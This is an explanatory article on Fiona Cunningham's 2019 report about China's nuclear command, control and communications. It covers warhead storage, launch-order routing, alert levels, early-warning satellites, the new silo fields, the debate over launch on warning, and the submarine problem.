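# Fiona Cunningham's study of China's nuclear command, control and communications

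## What the report is and how it was researched

*Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* is a report by the political scientist Fiona Cunningham on how China's leaders keep control of their nuclear weapons and how they would send an order to use them. Two research organisations, the Nautilus Institute and Technology for Global Security, published it in July 2019. Cunningham worked from open sources, many of them in Chinese, and concentrated on China's land-based missiles, the oldest part of the nuclear force and the part outsiders know most about. She describes her remarks on missile submarines as partly speculation.

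Cunningham's main thesis is that China designed its nuclear command system primarily to give its top leaders strict control over the alerting and use of nuclear weapons. Ensuring that the system can survive an attack is the second priority, and when the two have conflicted, Chinese leaders have chosen control.

### What nuclear command and control involves

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) are the people, procedures, sensors and networks through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. The term is mainly American. Hayes (2021), in *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific*, observes that nuclear-armed states share no definition of it and that some may not use such a term. Cunningham found an entry for the missile force's "command information system" in the Chinese military's official glossary, but no legal definition in any public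 source.

Peter Hayes, who directs the Nautilus Institute, borrows a list of five functions of nuclear command, control and communications from the US Defense Department: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, bringing decision-makers together to confer, receiving the leader's orders, and directing the forces. In a war, these would happen roughly in sequence. Radars detect missiles in flight, or instruments that measure shock waves, radiation and electromagnetic pulses confirm a nuclear explosion. Leaders then confer and decide. In China the decision belongs to the Central Military Commission (CMC), the Communist Party body that commands the armed forces, together with the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest political leadership. Their order then has to reach the missile units in a form the crews can recognise as genuine, and the crews have to prepare and fire the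 weapons.

A nuclear command, control and communications system has to ensure that crews can and will use nuclear weapons when a valid order comes (positive control), and that no one ever uses them without one (negative control). Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues (2019) note in *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* that specialists call this the "always-never problem", because measures that serve one aim often damage the other.

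According to Cunningham, the Rocket Force, which runs China's land-based missiles, kept its warheads in peacetime in a central depot inside a mountain in Shaanxi province, away from the missiles. A crew without a warhead cannot fire one, whether by accident or in a mutiny, so negative control is very strong. But before the crew could obey a genuine order, someone would have to take the warhead from the depot to the unit and fit it to the missile. An enemy who struck first could try to destroy the depot or cut the roads. Fitting the warheads in advance would remove this weakness but bring back the danger of an unauthorised launch.

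Technical locks on the weapons partly solve this problem. Cunningham thought China probably had them by 2019, which would have made separate storage redundant as a safeguard. China's leaders kept the practice anyway, which she treats as a sign of how highly they value control.

### No first use and the timing of retaliation

In the statement that accompanied its first nuclear test, in 1964, China pledged not to be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. In a March 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Cunningham traced the pledge to Mao Zedong's view that nuclear weapons serve to deter other nuclear weapons, while conventional wars call for conventional arms. She said the pledge also set China apart from the two superpowers and perhaps made its weapons less of a challenge to them, and that a country of China's size could exhaust an invader without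 nuclear weapons. Civilian leaders control the policy, and military leaders cannot change it. She added that even civilian leaders would find it difficult to change because it came from Mao and Deng Xiaoping.

A government that intends to use nuclear weapons only in retaliation must still decide when to launch them. It can ride out the attack, waiting until the enemy's warheads have landed and then retaliating with whatever is left. Or it can launch on warning, firing after its sensors detect an enemy launch but before the warheads land. Riding out an attack leaves time to confirm that it is real, but enough weapons, leaders and communications links have to survive. Launching on warning gets the weapons away before they can be hit, but it depends on the sensors and on leaders who have only minutes to judge a report that may be false. It is also hard to combine with storing warheads separately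 from missiles, because the warheads would already have to be on the missiles.

Cunningham several times cites the work of Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar who was at Renmin University in Beijing when he wrote *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013). That paper lists four ways a country could be sure of retaliating after a surprise attack: a very large arsenal, quiet submarines with at least one always on patrol, mobile missiles that keep moving at random, and launch on warning from silos. Wu called the silo option dangerous because of false alarms. In his account, China did not have certain retaliation and relied instead on an attacker's doubt that it could destroy every Chinese weapon.

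Chinese experts disagree over whether launch on warning, which means firing after the enemy has launched but before any nuclear weapon has exploded, would break the no-first-use pledge. Gregory Kulacki, an analyst who discussed the matter with the writers of a Chinese strategy textbook, reports in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Chinese Military Strategy* that the answer is less obvious to Chinese policy-makers than it probably seems to American ones. Cunningham told ChinaTalk that she noticed a change of tone in her interviews in China between 2014 and 2016, when some experts began to question whether launch on warning violated the pledge.

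### The workshop and the author

Cunningham's report came out of a workshop on nuclear command systems around the world, held at Stanford University's Hoover Institution on 22 and 23 January 2019. The Nautilus Institute convened it with Technology for Global Security and Stanford's Preventive Defense Project, and the MacArthur Foundation funded it. About fifty specialists took part. Scholars had studied the American command system far more closely than those of the other eight nuclear-armed states, and Hayes told the participants that the field needed up-to-date profiles of all nine. He had in mind the precedent of independent scholars such as Desmond Ball, Paul Bracken and Bruce Blair, who had helped during the Cold War to spread the view that nobody could control a nuclear war once it had started.

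The organisers announced 29 papers. Cunningham wrote the profile of China, which never mentions artificial intelligence. Elsa Kania covered new technology in Chinese nuclear command in a separate paper. Technology for Global Security, now the Institute for Security and Technology, released a companion podcast, *Deterred by the Uncertainties* (2019), in which Hayes and Philip Reiner talked with Cunningham about her findings.

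At the workshop, held six months before the report appeared, some participants disagreed with Cunningham's central claim that China still ranked negative control above survivability. They generally agreed that the party leadership insists on strict control. Participants also asked whether China would go on storing its warheads separately. The summary by Hayes and colleagues gives no names because the meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they hear but not who said it.

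In 2019 Cunningham was a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation. She had completed a doctorate on China's choice of strategic forces for limited wars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2018. Much of the report's material on alert levels and command posts comes from a 2015 article on Chinese nuclear strategy that she wrote with M. Taylor Fravel.

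She is now an assistant professor at the University of Pennsylvania. Her book *Under the Nuclear Shadow* came out in January 2025. The Wire China's *Fiona Cunningham on How China Wields Its Weapons of War* (2025) summarizes the book's argument that China has found a new way to coerce its adversaries in future wars, using conventional missiles, cyber attacks and anti-satellite weapons, although it has fewer nuclear weapons and a weaker military than the United States. The book extends the 2019 report's claim about control beyond nuclear weapons. In the ChinaTalk interview, Cunningham said that for most weapons that could directly sway an enemy's leaders, China's top leaders have never delegated authority to lower commanders. The exception she found was cyber operations before the reforms of 2014 and 2015.

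### The evidence and its limits

Much of the report's technical detail comes from textbooks that the Chinese military wrote for its officers, especially *The Science of Second Artillery Campaigns* (2004). The Second Artillery was renamed the Rocket Force at the end of 2015. Cunningham used this book to describe the functions of the computer network that carries orders, the range of communications links, and the use of an officer to deliver an order in person as a last resort. Her account of how the network came into being relies mostly on a history that the missile force's political department published in 2008.

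Cunningham used military newspapers for glimpses of ordinary practice. In December 2014, for example, the missile force's own paper described brigade headquarters with four separate computer networks, one of them reserved for command. Such papers contain more than propaganda. She learned from secondary studies of the Chinese military press that some units had postponed exercises until the weather was ideal or their best people were available. For warhead storage and submarines, she relied mostly on other scholars.

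The main textbook was already fifteen years old in 2019 and the newspaper article nearly five, so some of what the report describes in the present tense applies to the years from about 2000 to 2015. Cunningham marks many of her statements as likely rather than certain. Her negative findings need even more caution. She found no evidence that Chinese leaders had authorized lower commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons, but a government that had done so would have good reason to hide it.

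In the ChinaTalk interview, Cunningham explained why this kind of research is possible. Every military has to teach its members and share information, and until about ten years before the interview, anyone could buy books in certain Chinese bookshops that showed what officers were studying. Deterrence also requires some openness, because a threat works only if the other side knows something about the weapons behind it.

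Cunningham said that open sources will not reveal China's war plans, the exact specifications of its weapons or the precise details of some military organisations. No source, including secret intelligence, can settle what leaders were thinking when they made past choices or what they would do in a crisis over Taiwan. She wished for Chinese equivalents of the joint doctrine manuals that the American armed forces publish, so that she could check whether the debates she had studied reflected real planning. She said researchers have lacked conclusive material on nuclear doctrine for the past two decades.

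China's reliance on concealment makes the shortage worse. Wu's *Certainty of Uncertainty* describes secrecy about the location of weapons as a main support of the Chinese deterrent, and he said in 2013 that American silos were easy to see on Google Earth while Chinese ones were not. The need to deter may lead China to disclose that it can retaliate, but it gives China little reason to disclose how an order would travel or where the command posts are, both subjects of Cunningham's report.

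Wu has also warned against reading too much into the 2004 textbook. The American political scientist Thomas Christensen had used it to argue that China might exploit the risk of nuclear escalation to make a stronger opponent back down. In *Issues in Sino-US Nuclear Relations*, Wu (2013) replied that the textbook gives only the missile force's point of view, and that the force carries out nuclear strategy made by the political leadership. As evidence, he cited a book of nuclear strategy guidelines that the Second Artillery printed in the 1980s and distributed to its schools and training departments. In 1989 the CMC formally criticised the force's leaders for exceeding their authority.

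Others who have worked with the textbook describe it similarly. Kulacki (2014), who translated a short section, calls it a classified training manual written by a committee of military educators for the officers and soldiers who operate the missiles. In *Chickens Talking With Ducks*, an earlier article published by the Arms Control Association, he pointed out that the textbook contains no challenge to China's nuclear policy and repeatedly states that decisions on that policy belong to the political leadership. Cunningham found passages about lowering the nuclear threshold in the missile force's leaked teaching materials, but no plan for a first strike if the threat failed.

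Wu's objection weakens Christensen's argument more than Cunningham's report. Cunningham uses the textbook mainly to explain how orders and information move, and a training manual is good evidence of that, or at least of what officers learned in 2004. Her claim about what the leaders want rests more on their actions. They placed the missile force directly under the CMC in 1967, and they kept storing warheads separately after technical locks had probably made this unnecessary. Her claim is still an inference, because the storage practice may have persisted out of institutional habit rather than because leaders preferred it.

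Wu also wrote in 2013 that there was too little public information about the missile force's command systems to tell whether its nuclear and conventional units shared them. Six years later, Cunningham tentatively suggested that the two groups' systems were becoming more separate, but acknowledged that open sources could hardly confirm it.

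## How China built its nuclear command system, 1964 to 2019

China tested its first nuclear device in 1964 and set up its missile force, the Second Artillery, on 1 July 1966. In 1967 the Central Military Commission (CMC) issued regulations that put the force's development, deployments, manoeuvres and operations under its own direct control. It commanded the army, navy and air force through regional headquarters. According to Cunningham, the CMC still commanded China's nuclear missiles directly in 2019.

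The regulations set out three levels below the CMC: the Second Artillery's headquarters, the missile bases and the missile battalions. By 2004 the force had added a fourth, the launch company.

China at first lacked the equipment to put these rules fully into effect, and the Cultural Revolution, the political upheaval of 1966 to 1976, slowed the work. Lewis and Xue (2012) write in *Making China's nuclear war plan* that the leaders limited the arsenal to a "minimum" means of retaliation and gave the force almost no other guidance. The Second Artillery developed its operational and targeting plans slowly, and China had no explicit nuclear strategy until the late 1980s.

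### The alert of October 1969

Cunningham found only one case of China putting its nuclear missiles on alert. In early 1969, Chinese troops attacked Soviet troops on their disputed border. The Soviet Union counterattacked, massed forces on the border and, in August, made nuclear threats against China. Marshal Lin Biao, Mao's chosen successor, was then running the military's affairs. On 17 October, he issued the "No. 1 Order", which put the whole military on alert, including the new missile units. He also dispersed China's leaders around the country.

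Scholars disagree about what the alert meant. Cunningham cites a 2006 book by John Lewis and Xue Litai, which claims the order explicitly included the missile force. In their 2012 article, Lewis and Xue added that China's small arsenal had deterred Moscow from a surgical attack, and that Mao knew it. Wu, whom Cunningham also cites, objects that the force was too weak to matter and that its DF-2 missile could not reach a Soviet city.

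Wu's objection weakens the claim about deterrence, which would hold only if Soviet leaders overestimated the Chinese force or feared even a small chance of a nuclear explosion somewhere short of their cities. The objection does not rule out an alert, since a unit can go on alert whatever the range of its missiles.

The episode is also poor evidence of how well the 1967 rules worked. Cunningham says there is very little reliable information about the missile force's role or Lin's intentions, and she leaves open whether the rest of the CMC agreed to the order. Some histories of the crisis report that Soviet jamming cut off front-line troops from their superiors. Cunningham thinks the jamming probably did not affect the nuclear units, but the military reportedly learned from it how easily an enemy could disrupt its communications.

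### From radio to an automated network

The early missile force depended heavily on radio. After 1973 the CMC and the General Staff decided that the Second Artillery would develop an automated command system, which the other services would later adopt. The computers carry orders and information, but the leaders decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A reference book the missile force published in 2012 uses "command automation system" as another name for any military system of command, control, communications and intelligence, and counts its operators as part of the system.

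By the end of the 1970s, a research institute inside the Second Artillery had overcome the unreliability of its computers and the difficulty of entering Chinese text. In October 1985, during a missile test launch, the force tested a Chinese-character microcomputer by using it to transmit the commander's spoken instructions to the units that had to carry them out. The test succeeded, and machines of this type became the nodes of a command network. The force also linked different makes of computer, borrowing standards from an American network system called Alpha.

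Cunningham reports that Chinese strategists and missile officers generally agree that from 1984 the Second Artillery could launch nuclear weapons without relying on other parts of the military. The Federation of American Scientists' *China Defense White Paper Describes Nuclear Escalation* quotes a later defence white paper, which likewise said that the force would answer a nuclear attack "either independently or together with the nuclear forces of other services".

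A written strategy came later still. In the mid-1980s the Second Artillery asked Major General Li Lijing to oversee studies of how the force should conduct operations. Li reported that he could not do this properly because China had no formal nuclear strategy to guide them. According to Lewis and Xue, some 50 to 60 experts from the military, the weapons bureaucracy and the Ministry of State Security met in Beijing between March and November 1987 to draft a strategy, and the CMC endorsed the final version two years later. By then, the rules on who could command the missiles were more than twenty years old. That fits Cunningham's view that control mattered most to China's leaders, although such rules are also much easier to write than a nuclear strategy.

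After the 1991 Gulf War, the Second Artillery began work on a larger system that combined command, communications, intelligence, electronic warfare and operational support. It installed the system in all its units in about 1998 and began making it compatible with the other services' systems. Commanders far from a launch site could now follow launch preparations by live video and audio, issue orders, and consult intelligence, maps and weather data.

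Civilian construction projects supplied some of the cables. In 1994 military leaders accepted that their communications needed modernising, but proposed that the civilian government take the lead, so that civilians could use the network in peacetime and the military in war. Cunningham thinks cuts to the military budget after 1985 very likely influenced this choice. The Second Artillery reportedly also has its own fibre-optic network, which she says "likely" began operating in 1999.

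Road-mobile missiles posed a further problem because their units could use cables only where they could connect to them. During the 2000s, the force corrected weaknesses in the automated network and created a mobile command structure for these missiles. It chose a design after more than two years of deliberation and trials in different environments.

Lewis and Xue also report that by 1998 military engineers could connect radios that used different frequencies. The engineers developed an underground system, resistant to blast and jamming, that could send signals through hundreds of metres of rock. They said it would provide a last resort for as long as the command centre survived. These claims come from Chinese military sources, which had an interest in presenting the equipment as a success, and the equipment is untested in nuclear war.

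### How a launch order would travel in 2019

A government that will use nuclear weapons only in retaliation has to know that a nuclear attack has taken place. In 1974 the Chinese military began building a system to detect nuclear explosions. During the 1980s it linked the system's reporting centres to the regional commands and the Central Military Commission, and by the end of the decade it had a network of detectors on the ground. The military's official glossary lists several signs of a nuclear explosion, including seismic waves, low-frequency sound in the air, sound in water, electromagnetic pulses and radiation, but it does not show which sensors the military had installed. Radars could detect missiles before they landed, but in 2019 they would have given only short notice.

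The CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee would then have to authorise retaliation. According to Lewis and Xue, the Standing Committee decides on a nuclear response and hands command authority to the CMC, which completes the operational plan and target list with the Standing Committee's general approval.

Cunningham writes that the order would then likely go from the CMC to its Joint Operations Command Center, to the Rocket Force headquarters in north-west Beijing, and on to one or more of six missile bases, in Liaoning, Anhui, Yunnan, Henan, Hunan and Gansu provinces. From the base it would go to a brigade, then a battalion, then a launch company. Lewis and Xue, writing before the military reorganisation of 2015 and 2016, described the order passing through the General Staff's Operations Department instead of a joint command centre.

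Each nuclear brigade relies on a communications regiment to keep its launch battalions in touch with headquarters. The regiment likely uses fibre-optic cable and satellites to reach its superiors, and short-range, line-of-sight radio within the brigade. Press reports from 2014 describe such units training to set up a field network with telephones, video conferencing and a command link within 30 minutes. They also practised changing radio frequencies rapidly and switching between satellite, wireless and wired links in case an enemy jammed one.

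If an enemy destroyed a missile base, orders could no longer reach the brigades under it by the ordinary route. The automated network allows for this through skip-echelon command, in which Rocket Force headquarters can send the order directly to a brigade, a battalion or even a single launch company. This makes the system more likely to survive an attack without loosening the leaders' control, because the order still comes from the top and lower units gain no authority to act on their own.

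Skip-echelon command requires at least one link between headquarters and the launch unit to survive, so the missile force's textbook calls for using radio, cable, fibre-optic and satellite communications together. If all of them fail, officers can carry the order to the unit in person, but that could take a long time, and they would have to find a mobile unit that was trying to stay hidden. Skip-echelon command also doesn't help if the leaders are dead, a problem that some states address by pre-delegating launch authority.

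The force also has alternative command posts. Cunningham lists basic, reserve and rear posts, to which commanders can add forward and directional ones. According to Lewis and Xue, the missile bases have command centres in hardened underground bunkers with their own power generators and decontamination equipment. The force also has airborne and truck-mounted posts for reaching launch battalions. Missile crews train to live underground for long periods with rationed food and water, which Cunningham presumes simulates riding out a nuclear attack.

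### Three alert levels or six stages

A crew must be on alert before it can obey a launch order, and Cunningham describes three tiers of alert. In the first, the normal peacetime state, warheads and missiles are in separate places. In the second, units prepare to carry out launch orders, and in the third they are ready to do so. The force staffs its reserve and rear command posts only in the second and third tiers.

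Lewis and Xue had published a longer, six-stage sequence seven years earlier, with four alert states followed by a two-part firing order. They number the alert states in the opposite direction, so Class 1 is the highest. The table shows approximately how the two accounts match.

| Stage in Lewis and Xue | What happens | Nearest tier in Cunningham |
|---|---|---|
| Standing alert | An attack is possible but unlikely; units keep to everyday readiness | First |
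| Class 3 alert | Intelligence points to a probable attack; bases speed up their launch preparations | Second |
| Class 2 alert | Intelligence confirms an attack; bases go to maximum readiness while leaders decide how to respond | Second |
| Class 1 alert | Leaders have chosen a nuclear response; selected bases stand ready to fire | Third |
| Preparatory firing order | Mobile units learn when to enter their launch sites; silo crews inspect their missiles | None |
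| Formal firing order | Units launch | None |

The two accounts differ mostly because they count different things. Cunningham lists states of readiness, while Lewis and Xue also include the orders that follow once the force is ready. They also split the preparation period in two, depending on whether an attack is probable or already under way. Cunningham's shorter list is therefore not evidence that China dropped stages between 2012 and 2019.

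Normally the CMC first sends a preparatory order, which describes the enemy's status, the unit's mission, the preparations and their schedule, and the time and place of the operation. It then confirms this with a formal order. In a confirmed emergency, Lewis and Xue write, the CMC can skip the preparatory order and move the force directly to a Class 1 alert.

Some of this may have been out of date by 2019. The missile force's 2004 textbook describes raising the alert level to warn an enemy, and analysts had taken it to mean that China might do so in response to conventional attacks on targets such as large dams or nuclear power plants. But the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015) points out that a passage in another military textbook, *The Science of Military Strategy*, appears to rule out any such use of the nuclear deterrent against non-nuclear attacks. The alert operations in the 2004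 textbook may therefore no longer be part of China's strategy. This casts more doubt on when China would raise the alert level than on the levels themselves, since a force that stores its warheads separately from its missiles needs an orderly way to get ready.

### Warheads, locks and the leaders' priorities

Raising the alert level matters so much in China because it releases the warheads from storage. Cunningham writes that they may leave the central depot in Shaanxi only when the CMC and the Politburo order a higher alert. The depot has the same military rank as a missile base. An equipment inspection unit attached to each missile unit "likely" takes charge of the warheads when they arrive. An enemy that cut off the depot could stop it from supplying warheads to missile units, even if skip-echelon command still got orders to those units past a destroyed headquarters.

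Until the 1990s this separation was the main safeguard against an accidental or unauthorised launch. In that decade scientists from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs the country's nuclear weapons, asked the United States for help with technical use controls. The best-known type is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States did not help with such devices. Cunningham writes that China "likely" developed its own controls, received Russian assistance, or both, but says very little is known about them.

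Cunningham infers that China's leaders ranked control above survivability, based partly on the fact that they kept storing warheads separately after they probably had locks to prevent unauthorized use. But if the locks made separate storage redundant, it gave the leaders no additional control, and a desire for control cannot explain why they kept it. The inference works only if separate storage was not redundant, either because the leaders did not fully trust the locks or because they wanted a second barrier in case the locks failed. Both are plausible, since a crew might defeat a lock but cannot fire a warhead that is hundreds of kilometres away. It is also only "likely" that China has such locks at all.

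The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China's Military Calls for Putting Its Nuclear Forces on Alert* (2015) gives a different reason for the practice. China's strategy required only that some of its roughly 250 warheads survive a first strike and be used to retaliate afterwards. Because China didn't need to launch quickly, it could keep the warheads off its missiles and hide them in tunnels and military installations. In this account, separate storage helps the warheads survive. A tunnel deep inside a mountain may well protect a warhead better than a truck or a silo would. The weakness is that someone must later take the warhead out and drive it to a missile while under attack.

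An opinion article in The Washington Times (2019) called the mainstream view that Cunningham summarised "almost certainly wrong". It argued that China and Russia protect their nuclear war plans and command arrangements with lies and disinformation, so analysts should not trust open sources. China has a motive to deceive, because storing warheads apart from missiles makes its no-first-use pledge more believable. But that motive is not evidence that the warheads were kept elsewhere, and disinformation is less likely in routine material such as newspaper reports on how fast a regiment can set up its telephones.

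Cunningham's ranking of priorities rests on a small number of cases, because most of what China built between 1985 and 2019 helped the leaders keep control and also helped the system survive. This was true of the automated network, the mobile command posts and the multiple communications links. Only a choice that forced the leaders to give up some of one aim for the other could show which they valued more. The clearest such choices in Cunningham's report are separate storage and the apparent absence of pre-delegation. Lewis and Xue list five principles that govern the nuclear force, including that the CMC alone decides on the use of nuclear missiles and that units must strictly protect their missiles, but the list does not set an order of priority for when the principles conflict.

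China may have stored its warheads apart from its missiles because its leaders put control first, or because they had never needed to launch quickly. The evidence up to 2019 fits both explanations, because China had no plan that depended on a quick launch. If it adopted one, leaders who put control first would still be reluctant to let warheads leave the depot, while leaders who had never needed speed would start fitting them to missiles.

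## Early warning, warheads and submarines since 2019

In 2019 China could not have launched on warning, because it would have had too little warning. Cunningham counted three large ground radars for detecting missiles, in Heilongjiang in the north-east, Fujian in the south-east and Xinjiang in the north-west. Such radars cannot detect a missile until it rises above the horizon, which for a missile from North America happens well into its flight. Satellites can detect the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch. China had no warning satellites, but Cunningham thought it was probably developing them.

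In 2019, Cunningham judged that China was unlikely to have a working early-warning satellite system for about another decade, and was therefore about that far from being able to launch on warning. Her footnote for the satellite forecast cites a 2015 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Her wording implies a decade counted from 2019, which ends in 2029, but a decade counted from the RAND study ends in 2025.

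### Warning satellites and the time to decide

The earlier date was closer. According to the Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), China probably launched two more satellites with infrared sensors in 2024 and early 2025. They are in geosynchronous orbit, where a satellite keeps pace with the Earth's rotation and can watch the same region continuously. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, put the likely total at five, which would mean three were in orbit before 2024. Their article is the latest Nuclear Notebook on China, a regular estimate of the country's arsenal by the Federation of American Scientists.

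The satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The large radars can then confirm the alert and add their own data. In December 2024 the Chinese military fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, which the Pentagon took as a sign that China could launch from many silos at short notice.

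In *Implications of a PRC Shift to a Launch-on-Warning Nuclear Posture*, a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Logan and Saunders (2025) concluded that China had the three things it needed for a "rudimentary" launch-on-warning posture: sensors that can detect and track an attack, forces that can launch at short notice, and a command system that can process the warning and send orders. They also concluded that China did not appear to have adopted the posture yet. Cunningham therefore overestimated by about four years how long China would take to gain the ability to launch on warning, but she did not say that China would use that ability once it had it.

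By a rough estimate, Chinese leaders would have about 19 minutes to check a warning of an American missile attack, confer and decide. This assumes that a missile takes 30 minutes to fly from the United States to China, a common round figure for intercontinental missiles, and that the alert comes after the reported four minutes. It also allows about seven minutes for the Chinese missiles to get away before their silos are hit, which assumes that Chinese crews would be as fast as American ones. A declassified 1975 RAND report, published by the National Security Archive (2019), gave that figure for the time from an American president's decision until Minuteman missiles reached high altitude.

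Most of the uncertainties in this estimate would leave the leaders with less time. If the three to four minutes start at detection rather than launch, the leaders lose up to another minute and a half. Chinese crews may be slower than American ones. A missile from a submarine in the western Pacific might arrive in 15 minutes, which would leave the leaders about four minutes. In that time, the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee would have to agree on a launch, using a procedure China designed for retaliating after an attack.

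### Why silos favour an early launch

Since March 2020 China has been building three fields of missile silos in its northern deserts, with 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. All 320 are for solid-fuel missiles, which crews do not have to fuel before firing. China is also building 30 silos for its older liquid-fuel missiles. The Pentagon estimates that China has likely loaded missiles into more than 100 of the 320 silos and that it very likely intends these missiles for an "early warning counterstrike".

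In a ChinaTalk interview, co-host Michael Horowitz asked Cunningham why a country with a growing arsenal would consider launch on warning. Countries usually consider it when they fear losing their weapons in a first strike, and a growing arsenal should reduce that fear. Cunningham answered that it depends on which weapons the country relies on. A missile on a truck survives by moving and hiding. An enemy can see a silo and aim at it, so silos protect a force only if there are too many to destroy. She thought silos add little to a second strike unless their missiles launch before the enemy's warheads arrive.

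Cunningham gave two further reasons. A threat to retaliate may deter less if it takes weeks to bring missiles out of caves. In interviews after she finished her book, Chinese experts also acknowledged that the United States was getting better at finding road-mobile missiles, which they had considered safe.

Silos could also be useful without launch on warning. An attacker that cannot tell which silos hold missiles has to aim at all of them, which uses up warheads on empty ones. This would be a new form of the uncertainty that Wu Riqiang described in 2013 as China's main protection. Kristensen and colleagues likewise think China could keep its existing strategy even with many new silos and better warning.

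They are also cautious about evidence from training. In November 2021 a launch battalion on exercise learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The commander ordered the crews to fire from where they were instead of evacuating, the usual response. The Chinese account of the exercise does not specify whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional. A unit might also practise this simply to avoid losing its missiles in a war that had already begun.

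China's arsenal grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 in 2026. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, attributes the expansion to a change of adversary. China built its force of the 1980s against the Soviet Union and stopped once that force could hit Soviet cities. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they doubted that a small force could survive an American strike and then get through American missile defences. According to Zhang, they set the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. If so, they decided about three years before Cunningham described a small force with slow retaliation, and her open sources did not reveal the decision.

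### The dispute over no first use

In October 2019, three months after Cunningham's report appeared, Fu Cong, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, called on all nuclear-armed states to give up launch on warning. Kulacki (2019), in *China Rejects Policy of Nuclear Launch on Warning of an Incoming Attack*, described this as an unprecedented official statement. Some military publications had already indicated for several years that China could adopt the practice, and the Pentagon now reports that the Rocket Force trains for it.

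Launch on warning is compatible with China's no-first-use pledge if a nuclear weapon counts as used when the enemy launches it, but not if it counts as used only when it explodes. On either definition, a launch in response to a false alarm would make China the first user. Some of the Chinese strategists Cunningham cites object to launch on warning because of this risk. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, reports that Chinese military engineers have studied how to suppress false alarms from infrared satellites.

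Fu's statement is good evidence of the foreign ministry's position in 2019 but much weaker evidence of the CMC's plans. China was digging silos within six months. It may have wanted other countries to give up launch on warning while it acquired the option itself, or its diplomats may not have known about the plans.

### Where the warheads are

Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security estimates that storing warheads apart from missiles would delay Chinese retaliation by hours or possibly days, while launch on warning would give leaders only minutes to decide. Where China keeps its warheads is therefore better evidence of its intentions than the number of satellites or silos, but it is much harder to observe.

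Kristensen and colleagues examined images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading of missiles at any of the three silo fields, though they add that China may have loaded missiles without the images showing it. Timing may also explain part of the disagreement with the Pentagon, since many of the Pentagon's figures stop in late 2024 or early 2025, according to War on the Rocks. The Pentagon counted 550 launchers for intercontinental missiles but only 400 missiles, so at least 150 launchers were empty.

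Kristensen and colleagues think China still stores nearly all of its warheads separately from the launchers, so even a silo with a missile in it may not contain a warhead. They add that crews may fit warheads to a few missiles during exercises, and that the "moderate" peacetime alert China describes may include a few units with warheads on their missiles or stored nearby. The Pentagon's 2024 report likewise described part of the force as at heightened readiness and the rest as keeping launchers, missiles and warheads apart.

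China seems to be preparing to keep warheads closer to the silos. Hami has two underground installations, which China completed in 2022 and 2023, and tunnelling began at Yumen in early 2025. Either site could store warheads, although nobody outside China has confirmed that purpose. Analysts have found no such installation at Yulin. Each missile base has its own unit for storing and transporting warheads. Brigade personnel would probably fit the warheads to missiles at the silo fields.

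Such stores would let China adopt a posture between the old practice and a permanent alert. In peacetime the CMC could keep the warheads a few kilometres from the silos. In a crisis it could order crews to fit them to the missiles, and the force could launch on warning only once they had done so. Kristensen and colleagues think a nuclear attack on China is more likely to follow a period of tension than to come as a surprise, so there might well be time to fit the warheads. This posture would protect the leaders' control in normal times but leave the silos useless in a surprise attack.

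If China finishes its three silo fields and still keeps warheads off the missiles there, that will be strong evidence for Cunningham's view that its leaders put control first. The evidence is weaker for now because all three fields are still under construction, and China has no reason to put warheads in unfinished silos.

### The purges and the Central Military Commission

A corruption investigation in 2023 gave China's leaders another reason to keep warheads away from the missile force. That July, as part of the investigation, they removed the Rocket Force's commander and political commissar and replaced them with officers from the navy and the air force. The Pentagon thinks these appointments reflect Xi Jinping's preference for loyal outsiders. Kristensen and colleagues think the purges make it unlikely that the leadership would give warheads to the military in normal circumstances.

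The investigations have reached the CMC, which Xi chairs. In November 2024 China suspended Admiral Miao Hua, who ran the commission's political department and recommended officers for promotion. In March 2025 the authorities reportedly detained He Weidong, one of its two vice-chairmen. The Pentagon's list of removals ends in May 2025, so it does not show who sits on the commission in December 2026.

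These are corruption cases, and none is known to have involved disobeying a nuclear order. But they matter for control because the CMC authorises launches. With fewer members to consult, it might reach a decision faster. There would also be fewer people to question a false alarm, and fewer left to give an order if an attack killed the others.

Launch on warning would also require the leaders to trust what the military tells them. US intelligence found in 2024 that the lids on some silos did not work properly, and in April and May of that year more than 30 silos at Yumen were under covers, probably for repairs. In March 2024 He Weidong complained of poor equipment and of false reports to the CMC's leaders. Leaders who had just discovered these problems would have good reason to doubt a four-minute-old alert from the same military. The Pentagon thinks the purges could eventually produce a more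 capable force, and the repairs have probably already made the silos readier for use.

### The submarine dilemma

Submarines make it harder for China to keep strict control of its warheads and still have a force that can survive an attack. On land, China can store a warhead in a mountain and send it out when needed. A submarine that goes to sea without warheads has to return to port for them before it can retaliate. If it carries them, its crew has complete nuclear weapons for weeks at a time, far from anyone who could physically stop a launch.

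The other difficulty is communication, because seawater blocks most radio signals and the very low frequencies that do penetrate it carry little information. Cunningham cites Wu's view that China reaches its submarines through two low-frequency transmitters, one in northern Shaanxi and one in Henan. She also cites work by the Chinese scholar Tong Zhao on research into airborne and satellite links as backups. If every link failed, officers could not deliver orders to a submarine by hand, as they could to a missile unit on land.

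China's leaders would then have to decide what a captain who loses contact should do. If he must wait for an order, an enemy could disable the submarine force by destroying its transmitters. If he may fire, the leaders have delegated launch authority in advance, and he might mistake a technical fault for the destruction of Beijing. Technical locks do not remove the problem, because a crew that needs a code from headquarters cannot launch after losing contact, and if the code is already on board, leaders must rely on the crew not to launch without permission.

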